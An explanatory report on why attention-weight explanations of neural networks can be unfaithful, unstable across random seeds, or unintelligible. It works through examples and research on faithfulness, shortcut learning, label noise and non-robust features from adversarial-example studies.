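# Why attention-based explanations of neural networks can be incorrect or unintelligible

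## What is an attention-based explanation, and how can it fail?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a doctor's note, into a prediction through a series of simple calculations, using settings (its parameters) learned from examples. Many networks include a calculation called attention, which is a weighted average over the parts of the input, with new weights computed for each input. The weights are usually between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, and a part with a larger weight counts for more in the average. An attention-based explanation presents these weights as the reason for a prediction, commonly by shading words or areas of an image. If a network classifies a film review as negative and the word "dull" has the darkest shading, a reader will probably conclude that "dull" determined the prediction.

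Such displays take almost no extra computation, since the network has to compute the weights anyway, and they often look sensible. To judge whether the reader's conclusion follows from them, we need to start with the arithmetic of attention.

### From scores to a prediction

Attention of this kind comes from machine translation. Earlier translation networks encoded the whole source sentence as one fixed-length vector (a list of numbers) and wrote the translation from that vector alone. Quality fell steeply as sentences grew longer. To fix this, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, introduced a network that keeps a separate vector for every source word and takes a new weighted average of those vectors for each word it writes.

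The same steps serve when a network has to classify something. An encoder turns each input i into a vector hᵢ. A scoring function compares hᵢ with a query, a vector that stands for what the network needs at that point, and returns a score eᵢ, which can be any number. A function called softmax then converts the scores into weights:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

Exponentials are positive, so every weight is positive, and dividing by their total makes the weights sum to 1. The network adds up the weighted vectors, c = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ, and a last layer computes the prediction, ŷ = σ(θ · c), where θ is a vector of further parameters and σ converts the result into a probability. Training adjusts the scoring function and the rest of the network to improve the predictions, not to make the weights informative to a reader.

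For example, three inputs might have scores of 2, 1 and 0, with each input's value a single number instead of a vector. The exponentials of the scores are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each exponential by that total gives the weights.

| Input | Score | Attention weight | Value | Contribution (weight × value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.665 | 0.1 | 0.067 |
| B | 1 | 0.245 | 2.0 | 0.489 |
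| C | 0 | 0.090 | 1.0 | 0.090 |

The contributions sum to 0.646. With θ set to 1 and the logistic function as σ, the predicted probability is 0.656. A shaded map of the attention weights would show A darkest, because A receives two thirds of the attention. But A contributes the least of the three, while B contributes three quarters of the total.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) made this point about transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. A transformer multiplies each transformed vector by its weight and sums the results, so a vector of almost no length adds almost nothing, however large its weight. They measured the lengths of these vectors in BERT, an early transformer for language. In a typical attention head (one of the many attention calculations that run side by side), the lengths stayed within about 22 per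 cent of their mean, a much narrower spread than the twentyfold range in the table. In the most variable head, though, the longest vector was about thirteen times the length of the shortest. For the markers that separate one passage from the next, larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69), so large weights on these markers added little to the sum.

An attention map can also mislead before any averaging starts, because each vector represents more than a single word. In the translation network of Bahdanau and colleagues, the vector for a word also carries information about the whole sentence, mostly from the neighbouring words. The map shades only the fifth word to show the weight on the fifth vector, even though that weight also applies to information about other words.

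Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that a weight "reflects the importance" of a vector for the network's next step, and they printed grids of weights. Reading weights this way is fairly safe in translation, because anyone who knows both languages can check the grid. In their example, the French "zone" correctly lined up with the English "Area", although the two words stand at opposite ends of their phrases. A reader can't check an attention map for a diagnosis or a film review in the same way. By 2019 researchers routinely showed maps for such tasks, and Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, stated the assumption behind this practice, that the inputs with high weights are responsible for the output. They knew of no earlier formal test of it.

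### The claim that there are two causes

Heo, Park and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Cost-effective Interactive Attention Learning with Neural Attention Process* that "not all machine-generated interpretations are correct or human understandable", and gave two main reasons. First, a model's correctness and reliability depend heavily on the quantity and quality of its training data. Second, neural networks tend to learn non-robust features, which help with predictions but which people cannot perceive. They added that such unreliability is highly problematic in safety-critical applications such as clinical risk prediction and autonomous driving.

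The passage is in the introduction to their paper, where it motivates the work that follows. It concerns machine-generated interpretations in general, and they introduce attention a little later as the one mechanism they chose to study. They give no source for the first reason. They credit the second to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, who experimented on image classifiers. A non-robust feature is, roughly, a pattern that predicts the label until a tiny change to the input disrupts it.

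The experiments in the main text test a remedy in which people correct the attention weights and the network takes the corrections into account. They cover five tasks: three forecasts of disease from yearly check-ups, judging a person's posture in a squat, and predicting New York house prices. Heo and colleagues report how well the models predict and how long retraining and human annotation take. They measure the disease forecasts by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who fell ill above a randomly chosen one who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

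None of this evidence isolates either cause. The closest test of the first cause used two comparison models, one trained without some randomly chosen records and the other without records that seemed harmful. On heart failure, the AUROC was 0.607 with all the records, 0.595 after random removal and 0.613 after removing the seemingly harmful ones. These differences are no larger than the reported spread of the scores, and they concern only the models' predictions. Nobody checked whether the models' attention maps had improved or worsened, and no experiment looked for non-robust features. The diagnosis may still be right, but it needs other evidence to support it.

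The argument also leaves out a step between its first reason, which is about whether a *model* is correct, and its conclusion, which is about whether an *interpretation* is correct. An incorrect model can still have an accurate interpretation.

### Three ways to fail

Imagine a hospital network that reads a patient's file and predicts whether the patient will be back within a month.

In one version, the attention map highlights "short of breath", which any doctor would find plausible. But deleting those words doesn't change the prediction, whereas deleting "discharged on Friday" reverses it. This map is unfaithful, meaning that its weights don't show which words the prediction depends on.

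In another version, the map highlights a particular clinic's letterhead, and the network does depend on it, because that clinic treated the sickest patients in the training data. At a hospital across the country, the letterhead doesn't indicate how sick a patient is, so the network predicts poorly. The map is correct even though the model has learned the wrong thing, and it would help an engineer find the fault.

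Now suppose the file includes a scan, and the map of weights shades a patch that looks blank to every radiologist. The network does use a faint pattern in those pixels, and the pattern also holds in new patients. The map is correct and the network predicts well, but the map shows only where the pattern is, so nobody can learn from it what the pattern is.

The word "incorrect" covers both an unfaithful map and a faithful map of a bad model, but the two problems need different fixes. Better data might stop the network from relying on letterheads. More data won't fix a map that misrepresents the network, and someone who trusts that map won't look for the problem. "Not human understandable" describes the blank patch, but a baffled doctor can't tell from the map alone whether it accurately marks something invisible to people or is simply wrong.

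The first cause given by Heo and colleagues applies to the letterhead example. A network trained on too few files, or on files from an unrepresentative set of clinics, can learn a rule that fails elsewhere, and a faithful map will then show that bad rule. The second cause applies mainly to the blank patch example. Ilyas and colleagues wrote that as long as models rely on non-robust features, we cannot expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. This reliance can also lead indirectly to an unfaithful map. A designer who insists on readable explanations may smooth away whatever people find meaningless, and Ilyas and colleagues warned that such methods hide features on which the model's predictions depend.

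Neither cause directly explains the unfaithful map. Even if a network had unlimited, flawless data and every non-robust feature were removed, the sums in the table would be the same, and input A could still receive 0.665 of the attention while adding 0.067 to the total. That mismatch comes from how attention computes its output, which the two-cause diagnosis doesn't cover.

### Faithful, plausible, intelligible

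Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, provide terms for distinguishing these cases. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and *plausible* if it convinces people. The "short of breath" map is plausible but unfaithful, while the letterhead map is faithful but would seem absurd to a doctor. The paper also mentions readability. This report uses the stricter term *intelligible* for an explanation from which a person can tell what the model used, which the map of the blank patch does not show.

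Their example of the danger is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. The judge is better off if an unfaithful explanation is also implausible, because it may then at least arouse suspicion.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot establish that it is faithful. If people already understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations improve users' decisions does not establish faithfulness either. They describe, for example, a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights,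 and their decisions improve, even though the highlights carry no information about how the model works.

By this standard, much of the checking done on attention maps tests their plausibility. When Heo and colleagues had physicians review the weights for a 30-year-old patient with cardiovascular disease, the physicians marked the attention on age as a false positive because the patient was young for the disease. That is a sound medical opinion about what a model should consider, but it doesn't establish whether this model used the patient's age.

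People are the right judges of intelligibility, by contrast. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) reports human studies of whether attention-based explanations improve people's understanding of the underlying model, and reaches the conclusion stated in its title. Such a result shows that readers gained little from the attention maps, but not whether the maps were false or just hard to understand.

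Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a matter of yes or no. Any explanation simplifies, so it will depart from the model on some input. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which model and on which kinds of input. That seems right, and it allows for attention to be a decent guide in one network and a poor one in another. Later work on attention maps has taken a similar approach. *There is More to Attention* (2025) statistically filters the attention maps of image transformers, then scores the results for faithfulness and, using recordings of where people look, for plausibility. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review the dispute and conclude that attention maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses about a model, which then need a causal test. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in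 Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) applies the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility to explanations of dementia forecasts.

### How to measure agreement

Testing an attention map requires another measure of what the model relied on, and Jain and Wallace used two. *Gradient-based importance* is how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in one input; they computed it with the attention weights held fixed. *Leave-one-out importance* is how much the output changes when one input is removed and the network recomputes everything.

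Each method ranks the inputs, and so do the attention weights. *Kendall's tau* compares two rankings. It is the share of input pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders, and it runs from −1 for a reversed ranking through 0 for no relation to 1 for an identical one. Jain and Wallace concede that many irrelevant words in more or less random order can lower tau even if the two rankings agree about the few words that matter.

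They compared two sets of attention weights over the same inputs using the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which takes the average of the two sets and measures how far each lies from it. It is 0 when the sets are identical and has a maximum of about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) when no input has weight in both. Reversing the weights in the table, so that C gets 0.665 and A gets 0.090, gives a divergence of 0.25.

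The three inputs in the table show how much an input's apparent importance depends on the measure used. With the weights fixed, changing an input's value changes the total by its attention weight times that change, so the gradient ranks the inputs as attention does, and tau is 1. The contributions rank them B, C, A, and tau between weights and contributions is −0.33. In the leave-one-out test, removing A makes softmax redistribute its weight to B and C, and the total rises from 0.646 to 1.731. Removing B lowers the total to 0.207, and removing C lowers it only to 0.611. A adds least to the sum, but removing it changes the total most, because its presence reduces the weight on B's large value. A reader relying on a map of the weights would overestimate what A adds but correctly see how much the total depends on A's presence.

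Maps that score each input separately rely on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, which is that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. Softmax violates this assumption even in an example this small. Jain and Wallace therefore do not treat gradients or leave-one-out scores as ground truth for judging attention. They claim only that consistently poor agreement between attention and several such measures should worry people who use the maps.

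Later work has not settled on a single test of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, since the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a tighter definition: the scores must predict the effect of interventions on the input within a set tolerance, and the interventions must be of a kind included in the model's training. Leave-one-out can easily violate the second condition, because a sentence with a word missing may be unlike anything in the training data. The change in the output then reflects how unusual the sentence is as well as how important the missing word was.

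## How do scarce or flawed training data produce wrong attention?

Heo and colleagues (2020) blamed both the quantity and the quality of training data, which cause different kinds of error. When data are scarce, several rules fit them equally well, and chance determines which one a network learns. Statisticians call the resulting error *variance*. Flawed data tend to lead every network to the same wrong rule, an error called *bias*. The data may be flawed because an irrelevant cue correlates with the label, the people who labelled the examples made a systematic mistake, or the sample is unrepresentative. Adding more data of the same kind reduces variance but not bias, and it makes the wrong rule look better established.

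### Two inputs that always agree

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and predicts

ŷ = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂

where a₁ and a₂ are attention weights that sum to 1. Suppose also that the two inputs are identical in every training example. If x is their common value, the prediction is (a₁ + a₂)x = x, however the network divides its attention. A network with a weight of 0.9 on x₁ and a network with a weight of 0.2 on x₁ make exactly the same predictions, and exactly the same mistakes.

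Training can't determine how to divide attention between two inputs that are always equal in the training data. Consider a model that learns one score per input, uses softmax to turn the scores into weights a₁ and a₂, and predicts a₁x₁ + a₂x₂. Widening the gap between the scores changes the prediction at a rate of a₁a₂(x₁ − x₂), which is zero when the inputs are equal. Training changes a score only when doing so would reduce the error, so the weights keep their random starting values. These depend on the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training.

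| Random seed | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Prediction when both inputs are 1 | Prediction when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |

The last column shows each network's output when x₁ and x₂ differ in use. If an output above 0.5 counts as a yes, seeds 1 and 2 give a yes and seed 3 gives a no. All three attention maps are faithful, since each network depends on the inputs in the proportions its map shows. But a reader who wants to know whether x₁ or x₂ matters for the outcome will get a different answer from each map, and the data give no reason to prefer one map over another.

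Extra examples help only if the inputs differ in some of them. If they differ in one case out of a hundred, a sample of 50 has about a 60 per cent chance of containing no such case, while a sample of 500 has a less than 1 per cent chance. Collecting more data fixes this kind of scarcity. But if the inputs differ only where people will use the network, and never where the data come from, more examples from the same source won't add the missing variety.

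Flawed data can instead produce the same wrong attention under every seed. Suppose the inputs vary independently and the true outcome follows x₁, but the clerk who recorded the labels copied them from x₂. The best fit is now a₂ = 1, so the networks make the same predictions and produce the same attention maps. They also score perfectly on any test set that the same clerk labelled. Training on ten times as many of the clerk's records would give the same weights.

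### Equal accuracy, different rules

Researchers call a learning problem *underspecified* when the training procedure and data allow many models that work differently but score equally well on test data from the same source. D'Amour and colleagues drew wide attention to this in 2020. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, cite them among others for the observation that repeated training on the same data can yield models of similar accuracy with "drastically different decision functions". They find this unsurprising because a network has many inputs and parameters, while the task has only a few labels. A label also gives the answer without the reason, so any rule that reproduces the labels satisfies the training objective.

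Accuracy scores can hide the problem. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates this with a language model fine-tuned twice in the same way but with different random seeds. Both versions reached 60 per cent accuracy, but only 20 per cent of their predictions overlapped. That is the smallest overlap possible, because two models that are each right on 60 per cent of cases must both be right on at least 20 per cent.

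### How much attention changes with the seed

Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, measured how much attention weights vary with the random seed. Using Jain and Wallace's tasks and code, they trained ten networks per task with identical settings but different seeds, then compared the networks' attention weights on the same test texts. The tasks were classifying film reviews, news, tweets about drug side effects and hospital records, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

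One of their measures, the Jaccard distance, takes the fifth of the words that each network weights most heavily and calculates how little the two sets overlap. Sentences in one of the film-review sets average 19 words, so the top fifth is about four words. If two networks share two of their four words, the two sets contain six different words in total, and the distance is 1 − 2/6, or 67 per cent.

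On average, 40 to 60 per cent of the most important units differed between seeds, while accuracy varied far less. On the longer film reviews, for example, the ten convolutional networks (which detect short runs of words) had an average accuracy of 89.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.79 points. In one case, two networks classified a text correctly and with high confidence while attending to completely different words. Runs with 100 seeds on three of the tasks gave similar patterns.

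The attention weights diverged most on hospital records about diabetes and least on short film-review sentences. The number of training examples can't explain this, since there were 7,734 diabetes records and 6,355 sentences. The texts differed much more in length, averaging 1,858 words per record and 19 per sentence. A long record probably contains many words that could serve as clues to the same diagnosis, so the problem of the two identical inputs would arise many times over. Some of the gap may also come from the measure, because long texts give two sets of weights more room to differ.

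Madhyastha and Jain repeated the comparison with gradient-based importance and with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a network's behaviour around one input. The results of both methods varied with the seed in much the same way as attention did. This makes it likely that the networks had learned to use different words, and not just that their attention maps had changed, because a quirk of attention alone shouldn't affect the other two methods.

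The apparent size of the disagreement still depends on the explanation method. *Signal or noise?* compares several methods, none based on attention weights, for highlighting the parts of an electrocardiogram that influenced a network's diagnosis. When the network was retrained from different starting values, the maps from SmoothGrad had a mean correlation of 0.82, while those from Guided GradCAM had a mean correlation of 0.29. Both figures come from the same networks, so much of the instability in the Guided GradCAM maps must come from the method itself.

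In *SEAT*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) used a seed comparison from Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019). They trained recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, on four text-classification tasks with different random seeds. For each task, they chose one network as the base and measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between its attention and that of the others. Their plots for film-review sentences and hate speech have heavy tails, meaning that attention changed a great deal between seeds on some texts.

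The paper's one worked example, with the transformer BERT, shows a much milder effect. On "This film is just plain horrible", a new seed changed the attention weights by a divergence of 0.008, about 1 per cent of the maximum, and the model's confidence that the review was negative fell from 99.9 to 97.9 per cent. The paper's larger numbers come from another test, in which replacing one word with a close synonym shifted BERT's attention by between 0.315 and 0.628 on the four tasks. That is a serious weakness, but the test measures how one trained network responds to a changed input, so it can't show whether the training data determine a single rule.

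Both groups proposed a remedy. Madhyastha and Jain kept a running average of the network's parameters during training, which cut the spread in accuracy by 72 per cent on average and, in one comparison, the divergence between attention weights by about 60 per cent. But on the diabetes records, the convolutional networks' accuracy fell from 87.4 to 85.9 per cent. Hu and colleagues trained substitute weights to give nearly the same predictions as ordinary attention, rank mostly the same words at the top, and tolerate small disturbances without changing the prediction. In the "plain horrible" example, this reduced the divergence between seeds to 0.0000065.

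There is some tension in that design, because a substitute that copies ordinary attention's top words will vary between seeds if those words do. In either method, stable attention means only that repeated training leads to the same weights, and the clerk's labels would produce perfectly stable attention too.

### Seeds and large training sets

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, tested whether the effect persists in language models, which have vast training sets. They trained 26 designs of small GPT-style models from scratch, most of them 50 times each. The models had between 2 and 12 layers and were trained on 2 billion or 9 billion words and pieces of words. Because the order of the attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, the researchers paired each head with the most similar head in the same layer of the retrained model, then averaged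 the similarity of the two attention patterns.

That pairing tends to raise the similarity scores, since every head gets its best available match. Even so, in one 8-layer model the average similarity fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again towards the last layer. It also dropped sharply as the test texts grew from 5 to 50 tokens.

Changing the random seed can change where a type of attention head forms in a model without changing what that type of head does. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that heads attending mainly to the preceding token formed in different positions in different training runs of a 14-million-parameter language model. Someone who learns what a particular head does in one model therefore can't assume that the head with the same number does the same job in another.

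Bali and colleagues made the heads considerably more alike by using weight decay, a setting that keeps shrinking the parameters throughout training. The two-input example suggests how this could work. Shrinking both scores towards zero brings every network to weights of 0.5 and 0.5, whatever its seed. The maps then match because of the setting the designer chose, while the data still contain no reason to prefer an even split. It is harder to say whether something similar happens in a full transformer, but the researchers found that layers with larger query parameters, which help to compute the scores, tended to be less stable.

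### Shortcuts, and whether a map that reveals one has failed

A spurious correlation is a link between an input and the label that holds in the training data but not where people use the model, and a shortcut is a rule that relies on such a link. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues found that an image classifier had learned a shortcut for horses. Many of the horse pictures in its training data came from one source and had that source's tag in a corner. Heat maps showed that the classifier relied on the tag. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

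Training with a new seed or more pictures from the same collection probably wouldn't remove this fault, because the tag did predict the label there. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports that the correlations it uses to locate shortcuts were stable across seeds in two kinds of image network, even though maps of the influential parts of an image can vary from one seed to another. This stability would be expected if all the networks had learned the same cue.

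I think the horse map should not count as an incorrect explanation, because it showed what the classifier relied on and so helped the researchers find the fault.

An accurate attention map leads to a correction only if someone recognises that the highlighted cue is irrelevant. A source tag on a horse picture is easy to spot, but it is much harder to spot a word that sounds relevant and merely happened to occur with the label in one collection of texts. Readers may then take the map as confirmation that the model reasons sensibly. Comparing maps from networks trained with different random seeds won't expose the problem either. The maps may disagree because the data fit more than one rule, and they may agree because the rule is correct or because every network learned the same shortcut.

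Random label errors mostly cancel out in a large data set, but they can still harm individuals. In *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise*, Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025) show that standard methods for learning from noisy labels can produce a model that performs well across a population while individuals face a "lottery of mistakes". They estimate who is at risk by training many models, each on a plausible corrected version of the data.

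Consistent labeling mistakes don't cancel out, and they can also make test scores misleading. *Impact of Noisy Labels on Dental Deep Learning* examines networks that detect calculus (hardened plaque) on dental X-rays. Consistent and inconsistent label errors both reduced performance, but the researchers saw the full drop only when they tested the networks against accurate labels rather than labels with similar errors.

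### Do explanations improve with better data?

Few experiments test how changing the size of the training set or the number of label errors affects explanations, and none seem to test this for attention weights. The closest evidence is about other kinds of explanation, or about the rule that a network has learned.

Tao and Shokri consider many explanation methods a poor guide to what a model does, so they tested directly what rule networks had learned. They trained networks to tell simple drawings of foxes, which had triangular heads, from cats, which had round ones. They then tested the networks on drawings with the other shapes removed, so that a network could succeed only by telling triangles from circles. Average accuracy across 30 networks was 58.7 per cent after training on 50 drawings, little better than guessing, and 84.6 per cent after training on 1,000.

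More data therefore seems to have brought the networks closer to the intended rule, though the bare shapes were unlike anything in training, which may have lowered the scores. The improvement wasn't always steady. In a similar task about which way a triangle points, accuracy on the corresponding test fell from 71.3 per cent with 50 training images to 67.3 per cent with 100.

The effect of more data is less clear when researchers score the explanations directly. *Explainability Metrics of Deep Convolutional Networks for Photoplethysmography Quality Assessment* describes 25 networks trained on 5 to 50 per cent of the data to judge the quality of optical pulse recordings. The more accurate networks tended to have better explanations, but none of the correlations was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Some networks with more than 90 per cent accuracy had poor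 explanations.

*Unified Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2024) varied the sample from 1,000 to 32,000 census records. Two sets of importance scores tended to agree more as the sample grew, but too unevenly for the researchers to conclude that more data makes explanations more alike. *Efficient Deep Network Architectures for Fast Chest X-Ray Tuberculosis Screening and Visualization* reports that training on a larger data set gave a map that concentrated much better on the diseased areas. However, that comparison shows one patient, and the researchers judged the maps by eye.

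Small data sets don't always give unstable explanations. *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers* (2024) compares word importances from classifiers trained on different random sets of 30 examples. The important words kept similar scores from one set to the next. Logistic regression with a standard penalty on large coefficients has a single best solution for any given data set, so the result can change with the choice of examples but not with the random seed. How much scarcity harms an explanation therefore depends on both the amount of data and how many different rules the model could learn.

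Evidence about label errors is just as indirect. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) studied networks that first predict human-named concepts, such as wing colour, and then derive the label from those concepts. Even moderate errors in the training annotations worsened both predictions and interpretations, and a small group of vulnerable concepts accounted for most of the lost performance.

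*Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition* (2024) assigned random labels to a growing share of an image dataset. As that share grew, three networks relied more evenly on coarse and fine patterns. The researchers interpret this as greater use of non-robust features. If they are right, poor data can also contribute to the second cause that Heo and colleagues named, so the two causes are not independent.

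### Attention weights with a margin of error

In *Uncertainty-Aware Attention for Reliable Interpretation and Prediction*, Heo, Lee and colleagues (2018) argued that attention can go to the wrong inputs because the labels give only the outcome, such as whether a patient died, and never which measurements mattered. They designed a network for medical records that shows which attention weights the data leave in doubt.

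An ordinary attention mechanism computes one score for each input, whereas theirs computes a mean and a standard deviation, draws a score at random from the corresponding normal distribution, and converts it into a weight. The mean and standard deviation both depend on the patient's record, so the weight on heart rate can vary more between draws for one patient than for another. The network makes many draws and averages the resulting predictions. On each draw, it also switches off a random part of its parameters, a technique called dropout, to represent uncertainty about the parameters themselves. This uncertainty should be greatest when data are scarce, as with a rare disease.

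The researchers compared this with a network that had ordinary attention. In predicting deaths in intensive care, the AUROC rose from 0.765 to 0.783, a modest gain given a margin of about 0.02 on each figure. The average gap between the network's confidence and its actual accuracy shrank more clearly, from 7.2 to 4.2 percentage points. The attention also picked out 87 per cent of the variables that clinicians considered meaningful, up from 75 per cent, though this shows only that the maps had become more plausible.

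One patient had just gone onto a ventilator and had become less conscious, and the network gave weight to both facts with little spread. It also gave weight to urine output, possibly only because the previous measurement was missing. The spread for that weight was wide, which would have given a doctor reading the map a reason to discount the weight on urine output.

Heo and colleagues also added random noise to the intensive-care data. With a threshold of 0.01 on the attention weights, their network identified 86 per cent of the noisy features, while the ordinary network identified 59 per cent. The test may have been easy, because both networks had slightly higher AUROCs on the noisy data than on the original.

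The spread of the attention weights is less informative when inputs duplicate each other. In the two-input example, the prediction is x however attention is divided, so random variation in the weights doesn't affect it, and training neither widens nor narrows that variation. Only uncertainty about the parameters could show that the data don't determine how attention should be divided.

Neither kind of uncertainty reveals a consistent bias in the training data. Random variation in a weight normally adds error to the predictions, so training narrows the spread of weights on inputs that reliably predict the recorded label. The source tag on the horse pictures is such an input, so the network would probably give it a large weight with a narrow spread. Dropout wouldn't help, because every thinned version of the network would have learned from the same pictures. To make the network less certain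 about the tag, someone would have to add pictures of horses without it, or cars with it, to the training data.

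## What are non-robust features, and can people perceive them?

The second cause that Heo and colleagues named is patterns that predict the label just as well as the visible source tag in the horse pictures, but that people supposedly can't perceive. The idea comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to change the network's answer. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern of pixel changes to a picture of a panda, and the network labelled the result a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence.

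Researchers at first tended to see such errors as faults in the network, perhaps caused by overfitting or by the huge number of pixels in an image. Ilyas and colleagues proposed instead that the small changes alter something that helps predict the label but that people don't use.

### Useful, robust and non-robust

In their framework, a feature f is any function that turns an input into a number. One feature might measure how furry the animal in a picture is. Ilyas and colleagues scale every feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and for simplicity they take just two classes, with labels y of +1 and −1. A feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label:

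E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Here E is the average over all inputs x and their labels y. The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label, so a positive average means the feature carries information about the class.

A feature is *robustly useful* if it still correlates with the label after the worst change that the rules allow:

E[min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

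Δ is the set of allowed changes, usually all changes up to some small size. For each input, the minimum is reached at the most damaging change δ in that set.

A *useful non-robust feature* correlates with the label on unmodified inputs, but the worst allowed changes to those inputs destroy or reverse the correlation. Ordinary training rewards a network only for predicting the label, not for using robust features to do so. As Ilyas and colleagues put it, a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature.

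### A hundred weak clues

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple model in which one can calculate all of this. Suppose a classifier receives 100 numbers and must predict a label, which is either 1 or −1. Each number has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.3 times the label. The sign of any one number matches the label only about 62 per cent of the time.

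The average of all 100 also has a mean of 0.3 times the label, but its standard deviation is only 1/√100, or 0.1. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign is right about 99.9 per cent of the time.

Now someone shifts each number by 0.6 against the label. This would be hard to notice in any single number, because the numbers ordinarily vary by more than that. But the average moves from 0.3 to −0.3 times the label while its standard deviation stays at 0.1, so its sign now differs from the label's about 99.9 per cent of the time. In terms of the definitions, the average (scaled to a variance of 1) has a correlation of 0.95 with the label before the shift and −0.95 after it.

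Whether a feature counts as robust depends on how large a shift the set Δ allows. If the limit is 0.2 instead of 0.6, the worst shift leaves the average at 0.1 times the label. The average still has a correlation of 0.32 with the label, and its sign is right 84 per cent of the time, so it now counts as a robust feature.

Tsipras and colleagues also included one strong input, which equals the label 95 per cent of the time and its opposite otherwise. A shift of 0.6 can turn a 1 into 0.4 but can't change its sign, so a classifier that uses only this input is right 95 per cent of the time with or without the shift. It gives up almost five points of accuracy for that stability. They proved that some trade-off is unavoidable here, because any classifier with at least 99 per cent accuracy without the shift has at most 19 per cent accuracy with it.

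Even with unlimited data, an accurate classifier would have to use the weak inputs, because they do predict the label. Non-robust features are therefore a different problem from scarce data, though Tsipras and colleagues note that a classifier with a limited training set can also pick up brittle features from noise.

To stop a network from using non-robust features, the designer has to change the training. *Adversarial training* alternates between two steps: find the allowed change to each training input that most increases the network's error, then adjust the parameters to reduce the error on the changed inputs. In symbols, it looks for the parameters θ that minimise

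E[max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ)]

where L is the error. A feature that an allowed change can reverse becomes a liability under this rule. For a common kind of linear classifier, and with weak inputs a little stronger than those above (a mean of at least 0.4), Tsipras and colleagues proved that ordinary training gives over 99 per cent accuracy on untouched inputs and under 1 per cent on shifted ones, while adversarial training gives 95 per cent on both. They also found that adversarially trained image networks respond to parts of a picture that make more sense to people.

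### Stripping the pictures

Real photographs don't come with a list of their features, so Ilyas and colleagues had to separate robust features from non-robust ones indirectly. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour images in ten classes, such as horse, ship and cat.

Their first experiment started with an adversarially trained network, which should depend mostly on robust features. They fed it a training picture, such as one of a horse, and recorded the activations in its last layer before the classification. Then they picked another training picture at random, such as one of a ship, and adjusted its pixels in 1,000 small steps until it produced nearly the same activations as the horse. They labeled the new picture "horse". Whatever remained of the ship couldn't help to predict that label, because they had picked the ship without regard to the horse. In theory,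 the only useful features left in the resulting collection of pictures were those that the adversarially trained network used.

They trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way, then tested it on unaltered and adversarially changed CIFAR-10 pictures. Colour values ran from 0 to 1, and they measured the size of a change by squaring the change in each value, adding the squares and taking the square root. A change of size 0.5, spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 colour values, alters each by less than 1 per cent of its range.

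| Training | Untouched pictures | Changes up to 0.25 | Changes up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on stripped pictures | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on control pictures | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the stripped pictures made a network much harder to fool, raising its accuracy under the smaller changes from 4.49 to 48.20 per cent. The control pictures were made by the same procedure, except that the activations to match came from an ordinary network. Training on them gave almost no protection, so the procedure itself can't explain the improvement. Networks of a different design gave the same results, so the pictures don't merely carry over the settings of the network that helped to make them.

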